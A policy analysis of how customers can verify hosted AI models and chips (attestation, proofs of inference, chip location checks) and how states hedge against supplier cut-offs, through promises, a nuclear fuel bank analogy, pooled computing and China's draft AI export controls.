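A customer using an open-weight model can compute the correct hash from its own copy. With a closed model, the customer can check only that the host is running the same file it ran last week or runs for another customer. A matching hash doesn't show how the model will behave in a war, because a limit trained into the weights is part of the file and the hash would match anyway.

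Attestation is fairly cheap. Fleet Intelligence is free, although its attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The main drawback is that the customer must trust Nvidia to protect its certificates, publish honest reference values and run the checking service properly. A French ministry worried about an order from the US government, for example, would be relying on an American company to warn it. The customer must also trust whoever wrote or inspected the server software.

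Cryptographic proofs of inference remove the chip maker from this list. Inference is the running of a finished model, and a proof shows that an answer came from a particular model:

1. The host publishes a commitment, a code that fixes which weights it is using without revealing them.
2. When a request arrives, the host runs the model and expresses the calculation as a large set of equations.
3. It produces a proof that the equations hold for the committed weights, the customer's request and the answer.
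4. The customer checks the proof on its own computer, without seeing the weights.

Here the customer has to trust the mathematics and the code that implements it. The customer also needs some reason to believe that the host committed to the right weights. In 2024, Gao and colleagues considered these methods too slow for large language models, citing work from 2022 in which a single proof for a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes. That figure is too old to show how long a proof takes now, but the host would still have to do extra computation for each answer it proves.

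| Method | What it can show | What the host must do | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The answers differ from those of a reference model | Nothing, as long as it answers requests | Whoever provides the reference |
| Attestation | The chip and firmware are genuine and, with further measurements, the software and weights match known files | Use suitable chips and report their measurements | The chip maker and the authors of the software |
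| Proof of inference | One answer came from the committed weights | Compute a proof for the answer | Whoever vouches for the weights and the proof software |

A host could pass either of the last two checks and still hold back part of the service. It might slow the customer's requests, put a filter in front of the model or add hidden instructions to a prompt, unless the attestation or proof covers those steps. It could also ignore some requests, which would then produce no proof to check. Above all, neither attestation nor a proof shows that the service will continue tomorrow. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June 2026, and would have lost it even if Anthropic had proved that morning that every answer came from that model.

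### How suppliers check their conditions

Arms suppliers mostly verify restrictions through inspections. The US Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the government sells or gives away, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers companies' direct sales. For most equipment, officials make occasional visits and review records. For sensitive items that a thief could easily carry off, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, they check each serial number.

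Verifying restrictions is difficult in a war. In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for more than $1 billion of the roughly $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment that Washington had sent to Ukraine. American staff could not safely visit units at the front, so they relied partly on Ukraine's own counts. The inspector general had not examined whether anyone had diverted the weapons, so the overdue inventories were not evidence of theft. Inspection works better for the rule against passing weapons on than for rules about targets. An inspector can find that a missile is missing from a depot, but if the army says it fired the missile, he usually can't tell where it landed.

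The host of an AI model can check far more, because it can log every request, but it has difficulty judging what a request is for. A request to translate an intercepted message looks much the same whether an army will use the answer to rescue hostages or to choose a target. The host also can't see what happens to an answer once the customer copies it. Some hosts choose to see less than they could, as Microsoft did when it reviewed an Israeli unit's use of its cloud using only business records.

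Hosts also check customers' identity and ownership records, and the American chip rule of November 2026 depends heavily on these records. But a customer can use a front company, or resell its access once approved. Good records therefore show who opened an account more reliably than who is using it.

### Where a chip is

A chip supplier can instead check where its chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses "landmark" servers at known places. A server sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least about 37 milliseconds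 to reply to a server there. With several landmarks, the supplier can narrow down the location.

The system would not need new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports a former Intel engineer's view that Nvidia could add it through a firmware update without much work, and cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the system is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not always which data centre it is in.

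Voltgrid News also reports a warning that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location. Even an accurate location does not show who is using the chip, so the method would not detect a Chinese company renting one in Malaysia. The supplier still needs customer checks to detect that.

#### China's questions about the H20

Chinese officials suspected that Nvidia's chips could already do this and more. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a downgraded chip made for the Chinese market that Washington had recently cleared for sale. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no ‘kill switches and backdoors'*, the accusation was that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown.

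Nvidia denied, in English and Chinese, that its chips have backdoors or kill switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such controls would create a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, and in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia defended software that customers choose to run, which it distinguished from hardware controls.

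Nobody has published technical evidence that the H20 contained a kill switch. China could take the chips apart, which a customer with hosted access cannot do, but a hidden function among billions of transistors is very hard to find or rule out. The regulator may also have welcomed a reason to steer Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. But it had some grounds for suspicion, because American politicians were openly proposing to track such chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* connects the dispute with their bill, the Chip Security Act.

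#### American proposals to track chips

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, his version would have required advanced chips to carry security mechanisms before export, possibly including regular location checks, and would have made exporters report evidence of diversion. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification.

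Descriptions of the later versions conflict. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) described it as light regulation that did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown and accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms. Supporters in the House listed mandatory location verification among the bill's provisions, in a summary that Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats.

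Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which Congress still had to pass. She writes that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If so, a company might be able to comply by keeping good records of its chips, without any tracking signal.

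The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still add one by choice, and a later law could require one. The passage therefore doesn't give foreign buyers the promise about future chips that an actual ban would.

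Nvidia changed its position on chip tracking before Congress acted. An industry group it belonged to had called tracking untested and perhaps infeasible. In 2025 Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service that could read data from chips but not change their settings, and repeated that its chips contained no tracking hardware. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the service so that BIS could audit the location of their chips. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

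The service already covered more than 100,000 chips, by Nvidia's count. The company gave no starting date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it disclosed no penalties for refusing. A foreign neocloud that wants more Nvidia chips can no longer choose whether to use the software, although Nvidia's 2025 argument for the software relied on customers having that choice. Nvidia can still fairly say that it has not built a tracking device into its chips.

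### When a check becomes a control

Each of these checks gives the supplier information or power beyond what it needs to enforce its conditions.

| Check | What it shows the supplier | What it misses | What else the supplier gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms inspection | Which weapons are still in store | Where the army fired the rest | Knowledge of the recipient's stocks |
| Usage logs | Requests, answers and amount of use | The purpose, and later use of the answers | A view of operations, and a basis for blocking single requests |
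| Customer checks | Who holds an account and who owns the customer | Front companies and resale | A list of whom to cut off |
| Chip location | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it, and for what | A map of data centres, and grounds for refusing new chips |

The F-35's network has the same double use. After a flight, crews download the aircraft's recordings, which analysts use to improve the mission data that protects pilots on later flights. The recordings could also show the United States where an ally has been flying. Several countries have built firewalls to keep some of their data private, but analysts then have less information for improving the mission data.

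Location checks do not have to include a way to stop a chip, and current proposals do not require one. But IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper by an American policy institute that favours location checks, says regulators might later add one. If chips had suitable built-in controls, a regulator could lock or slow down those that turned up in a forbidden place. A recipient that accepts tracking therefore has to consider what a future government might add to it.

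A recipient can protect itself by hiding more from the supplier, but this limits what the supplier can check. If a ministry uses confidential computing to keep its requests secret, the host can't tell whether the ministry is translating hospital records or planning air strikes. They could agree to run a small program inside the protected area that compares each request with the use conditions and reports only breaches. The ministry would want to inspect this program for hidden rules, and the host would want to update it when customers found ways round it. The ministry would then have to inspect every new version, and if the program could also block requests, whoever controlled the updates could cut the ministry off.

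A check that protects the buyer can also make it more dependent on the supplier. Suppose the ministry owns its chips and, to guard against altered firmware, sets its servers to start only after Nvidia's online service has verified them. If the service stopped responding, perhaps because of an American order, the servers would not start. The ministry could avoid this by saving a copy of the reference values and checking the chips' signatures itself, but it would still need new values from Nvidia each time it updated the firmware.

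## Promises and hedges against a cut-off

Even a customer that has thoroughly checked a service can't know whether the supplier will still provide it next year. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said Europe should make sure that "nobody has a kill switch" over its critical systems. American companies can't promise this, because an order from their government overrides their contracts. Chavez argues that the US government would also struggle to make such a promise credible. The government's power to cut customers off comes from statutes that last until Congress repeals them, while a promise to use that power sparingly usually rests on an executive order or a policy, which a president can revoke. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office.

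### What breaking a promise costs

Suppose a supplier would gain 20 by cutting off a recipient in a trade dispute and 200 by doing so in a war, and would lose 10 in sales either way. Without a promise, it would cut the recipient off in both cases. If it would lose another 50 by breaking a public promise, it would keep supplying the recipient in the trade dispute but not in the war, when the recipient has most to lose. For a war, the recipient needs a hedge that still works after the supplier breaks its promise.

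| Device | What breaking it would cost the supplier | What the recipient would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds for a cut-off | Embarrassment, and perhaps a lawsuit | Evidence that the supplier broke its own rules |
| Notice and a chance to remedy | The same, though surprise may be worth it | Nothing, if the cut-off is immediate |
| Continuity for essential services | Blame for harm to patients and the public | Nothing, unless it can run the service itself |
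| Code held in escrow by a third party | Lost business | An ageing copy of the software |
| Encryption keys held by the customer | Nothing, as the keys don't prevent a cut-off | Secrecy for stored data, but no service |
| Agreement between governments | Retaliation, and doubts among other partners | Whatever it has already received |
| Statute | A court case, or the votes to change the law | A legal claim, until Congress acts |

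American cloud companies sell several of these measures under the name of sovereign cloud. As Chavez describes these services, EU residents operate Amazon's European cloud, which Amazon governs separately from its other regions. Microsoft has promised European oversight of its operations in Europe and pledged to challenge any order to suspend them. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if the US government forced Microsoft to suspend its European operations. Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cut-off, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to contest it, but can't prevent it.

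The Swiss copy would help only a partner with the servers and engineers to run it, and somebody would have to write new security updates. An AI developer could similarly put model weights in escrow, but it would have to trust the agent with its most valuable property, and the US government could forbid the transfer. None of the offers Chavez lists includes putting weights in escrow.

A supplier can also give up the ability to break its promise, as the United States did when it stopped buying GPS satellites that could degrade the civilian signal. A company that hosts an AI model keeps the ability to cut off its customers for as long as it runs the machines.

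An agreement between governments is harder to break if the recipient can withhold something in return. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) describes how the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June 2026. France had dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip export controls. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign and asked above all for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but he did not get even an informal guarantee.

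### Rules for American cut-offs

Chavez proposes that Washington limit its own power by rules, which would cover only allies and trusted partners that keep reciprocal security commitments. The rules would protect systems whose failure would harm the public, such as health care, core public services and critical infrastructure, and would leave out most other accounts that a provider holds. They would work as follows:

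- **Grounds.** Washington could cut a partner off for evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, forbidden military or intelligence use, a serious security breach, stealing model weights, or similarly damaging acts.
- **Notice.** Except in a narrowly defined emergency, it would warn the partner, name the legal authority it was using and allow time to fix the problem. Naming the authority would stop a government from presenting its order as a company's own decision.
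- **Order of steps.** It would try slowing the service or a supervised handover before a full cut-off. AI systems that essential public services rely on would keep running even after that.
- **Breadth.** If it restricted a whole model, it would have to justify the scope and choose the narrowest form that met the concern, for instance by limiting certain uses or users.

He would begin with the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected packages of American technology. Each deal would bind the government to these limits and require the companies to provide features such as customer-held keys, access logs and a way to move to another provider. If the terms worked, Congress would later write them into law.

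The US government has softened cut-offs before. It licensed exports that kept existing networks of the Chinese company Huawei running, and it let American users of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, receive updates for a time after banning its products. But Chavez points out that officials chose to do this case by case, and no rule required them to.

The rules might have considerably changed the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. Nobody had accused allied customers of anything on the list, so the Commerce Department would have had to use the rule on breadth and explain why every foreigner had to lose access to both models. Allied agencies that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems might have kept it. But the department could also have declared an emergency and issued the same order.

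The main objection to the proposal is that giving notice could be dangerous in an emergency. Officials who learn of a dangerous flaw may not have time to give a week's notice, and a partner that is diverting chips could use the warning to move them. The proposal therefore allows faster action in an emergency, but the officials who want to use this exception would also decide whether it applied. An expiry date would limit misuse. If emergency orders lapsed after ten days unless the government published its grounds, the Commerce Department would have had to explain its order by 22 June, though it could still have kept the technical details secret.

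Partners could also exploit gaps in a published list. A state that wanted to help a sanctioned company could look for a kind of help the list didn't mention, much as Chinese companies rented chips abroad that they couldn't buy. The phrase about similarly damaging acts would close such gaps, but it would also let Washington justify a cut-off nobody had foreseen. Washington could also misuse the list to punish an ally over trade, by claiming a serious security breach and keeping the evidence secret.

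Someone independent would therefore have to review the claim, but the proposal doesn't say who would review a cut-off. Writing about surveillance, Chavez warns that a statute may not be enough unless it also protects the adjudicators from the president, and the same would apply here. A statute also wouldn't bind Congress, which imposed the arms embargo on Turkey in 1975 over the president's objections.

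Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate for similar terms: published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. They also want these states to seek fallback purchase rights. The American government has so far shown little interest in giving Europe such assurances, and the "trusted partner" idea that the G7 discussed in June has not produced any.

### The assurance to the United Arab Emirates

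The Trump administration promised the United Arab Emirates (UAE) continued access to American chips as long as it met certain security terms. For chips, at least, this is the kind of promise that Europe wanted. Officials called it "ironclad" after a joint working group first met in spring 2026, according to Chavez. The promise grew out of a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and a later partnership between the American and Emirati governments added security standards, audits and joint oversight.

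No statute backs the promise, so a president could revoke it without asking Congress. But officials have repeated it in public, and breaking it without a good reason would make other buyers doubt similar promises. It would also anger the UAE's wealthy government. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the UAE has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. The flagship project is a planned data-centre campus with five gigawatts of power.

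In exchange, the UAE accepted limits on its cooperation with China, the only other country that makes frontier models. The assurance therefore made a cut-off less likely but more harmful, because the UAE gave up part of its access to the alternative. The assurance covers only chips, so Washington did not break it by withdrawing Anthropic's two models in June, when the UAE lost them along with everyone else. A buyer with an assured supply of chips still needs assured access to a model, or its own model weights.

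It is too early to tell whether the assurance works. Officials called it ironclad only months ago, and the two governments have not yet had a serious public quarrel that would give Washington a reason to break it.

### The nuclear fuel bank

Countries that buy nuclear fuel have worried about cut-offs for much longer. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for two reactors at Tarapur in India for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that barred such exports to countries that didn't open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. India refused, and in 1982 the two governments arranged for France to supply the fuel instead. The 1978 law had in effect overridden the 1963 agreement, although the US government could say that India's test had changed the circumstances.

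Such disputes gave states a reason to enrich uranium themselves. This worried other governments because the same plants can make material for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore decided in 2010 to set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the kind that power stations use. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, and $10 million from the UAE. The reserve is in Kazakhstan, and since the end of 2019 the IAEA has owned its full stock of about 90 tonnes, enough to fill one large reactor.

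A state can buy from the bank if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Its supply for a power station has been interrupted, and it can't obtain fuel on the market or from another government.
2. It has an agreement with the IAEA that opens all its nuclear material to inspection.
3. The agency has found no diversion of that material and has no unresolved safeguards issue with the state.
4. It pays the market price in advance.

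The fuel bank protects buyers better than a promise because the original suppliers no longer control the uranium. If one of them cuts off a customer, the IAEA's director general can release uranium from the reserve under published criteria without asking that supplier. But Kazakhstan must still let the shipments out, and they have to cross Russia or China to reach the sea.

No state is known to have drawn on the bank, so it has not been tested in a crisis either. States that lost a supplier have usually found another on the ordinary fuel market, as India did. The bank is also least useful to states that deeply distrust suppliers, such as Iran. Iran owned a share in a European enrichment company but received no uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. It cited this to justify its own enrichment plants, and it kept enriching after the bank opened. Iran would have had trouble qualifying for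 the bank's fuel anyway because of its long disputes over inspections.

A similar bank for AI would hold model weights in a neutral country and release them to a state that had lost access despite breaking no rules. It would be harder to keep useful, because a leading model can fall behind within a year, while uranium stays usable for decades. The nuclear bank's uranium must also be made into fuel rods before it can be used, and few companies make rods for any given reactor. A state that received weights would similarly need enough chips to run them.

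### Hedges that middle powers can afford

When neither a promise nor a bank is enough, the recipient can pay for its own alternative if the expected loss from a cut-off justifies the price. Woodward and Rogoyski rule out training a frontier model as an option for almost every state. They expect a single training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 and a one-gigawatt AI data centre to cost nearly $40 billion. They recommend cheaper measures and give order-of-magnitude estimates of what those would cost.

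| Measure | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign model |
| Legal control over data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign suppliers |
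| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |

They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, along with an open-weight model that they can run at home. The country matters because a government can stop all the suppliers under its control at once. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of a cut-off in a given year. If these chances are independent, the customer loses both in 1 per cent of years. If half of each supplier's risk comes from a government order that would stop both, the figure rises to about 5 per cent. A second American supplier therefore protects a foreign ministry well if it has a dispute with one company, but gives it little protection against an order from Washington.

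Woodward and Rogoyski want organisations to practise switching to a fallback, because planning one isn't enough. They observe that the United States follows similar advice. Its June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security tells agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

Domestic data centres protect buyers from a cut-off less than their location suggests. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Many governments therefore now depend on American chips instead of American cloud services, though this does make a sudden cut-off harder.

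Britain, a fairly rich middle power, expanded its public AI computing capacity about tenfold in the year after January 2025. But its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws about 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain can run and test capable models but has to rely on diplomacy for access to the best ones.

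Smaller states can share the cost. The EU wants to help fund four or five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 chips, and the UAE has financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. Pooling works best when the members lose access at different times. Suppose ten states would each need 100 units of computing power after a cut-off, and together they own 300. If one state loses its supplier, the pool can cover its needs. But an order like the one of June 2026 would hit all ten at once, and an equal share would be only 30 units each. The members would need to agree beforehand whose hospitals and armed forces came first.

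### Europe's proposal and the American objection

The European Commission included pooled infrastructure and purchasing rules in a wider push for technological sovereignty. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels of assurance. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, while the highest would require control of the full supply chain, free of interference from non-EU countries. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, which would sometimes mean replacing a foreign service with a European one.

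According to Chavez, American providers might be shut out of the middle levels as well as the top, because American law gives Washington power over them. But the proposal would let the Commission certify providers from outside Europe, and he suggests that binding American rules on cut-offs could give it grounds to do so. If the Commission still refused, he would take the refusal as a sign that the act was meant to help European companies compete. That conclusion is too hasty, because a European government could reasonably think that a future American president might ignore the rules.

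Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department, called such policies backward and counterproductive in a blog post that Reiners summarises. Helberg did not address why Europe wants sovereignty. The strongest arguments for his view are that Europe could spend years and billions of euros and still run its services on American chips, and that it might fall behind if its agencies had to use weaker models in the meantime.

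Reiners agrees that Europe's fear of a kill switch is overblown. He sees the June order as a hasty response to a reported flaw, and thinks Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies than cutting them off from America's most profitable companies. But unlike Helberg, he concludes that Washington should guarantee access. He notes that the administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's exports to China because it feared that restrictions would send buyers to Huawei. By the same reasoning, uncertainty about American supply could send European buyers elsewhere.

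### Open weights and China's new export rules

Many of those buyers would probably choose Chinese open-weight models, which cost less and which nobody can switch off once a customer has a copy. The best are good enough for much everyday work but remain well behind in cybersecurity. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 against a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a different gap.

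Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model. At the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give for large clusters, 64 chips would cost roughly $2–3 million, and a government with many users would need several such sets.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries changed the outlook for future models with Announcement No. 48. It includes a draft list of technologies whose export China would ban or restrict, and a requirement, effective the same day, to register such exports.

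#### The draft list

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export controls, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry told journalists that the changes were not aimed at any particular country and that companies could still export most AI technology freely. To explain the draft, it cited the danger that hostile groups could obtain tools that write malicious code. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answers in full.

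The details matter for anyone who relies on Chinese weights. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, six of the AI entries would be bans and 17 would require a licence. The core technology of a large model, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
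- it meets a standard for being among the world's leading models.

A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a legal category for information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines this entry with the size test, but the law firm treats them as alternatives. The newspaper reports that Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed two trillion parameters and that Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion. The draft would therefore probably cover most of the next generation of leading Chinese models.

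The ministry promised that technology already public, for example through an open-source release, would fall outside the controls. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, so companies could in practice export as soon as they had reported. The American rule of January 2025, which Washington later cancelled, also used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applied only to models whose weights were not public. China's draft would still require licences for new open models, so officials could later start refusing them.

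Hosted access would remain free of these controls. The ministry said that offering a restricted model over a network, through an app or as online software would not count as exporting its technology, but installing it on servers abroad would. A German hospital could therefore use Qwen3.8-Max on Alibaba's machines without a Chinese export licence, but Alibaba would need one to install the model on the hospital's own servers. The draft is thus stricter about installed models, which the hospital could keep using after a dispute, than about hosted ones. In June, by contrast, Washington cut off a hosted service.

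#### The registration duty

Companies already have to register before they export any of the 40 listed technologies, and the duty lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. It also covers unfinished exports. Companies must register to transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or give a foreign party control of the company that owns it, and the ministry can add other cases. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

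Registration is not a licence. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the easier terms for open-source releases as law yet. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration duty. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to license. Public comments closed on 15 November, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), and two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft.

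Early signs suggest that registration has not blocked releases. A state broadcaster's social media account, quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, reported that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. But the report covers only two prominent companies in the first week, and a state outlet had good reason to publicise quick approvals.

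China gave foreign buyers more warning than Washington did in June, because it published the proposed thresholds and invited comments. Buyers can also keep the weights they already have. But China could stop issuing automatic licences during a dispute, and buyers would then get no newer models.

Washington may restrict the same models. In response to reports in July that it was considering limits on access to Chinese open weights, the Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking for rules based on a model's capability and use, and for Americans to keep access to open models that the rest of the world could already download. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments should store weights they have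 lawfully obtained and maintain the capacity to run them, because either the United States or China could close the websites and cloud services that distribute the weights.
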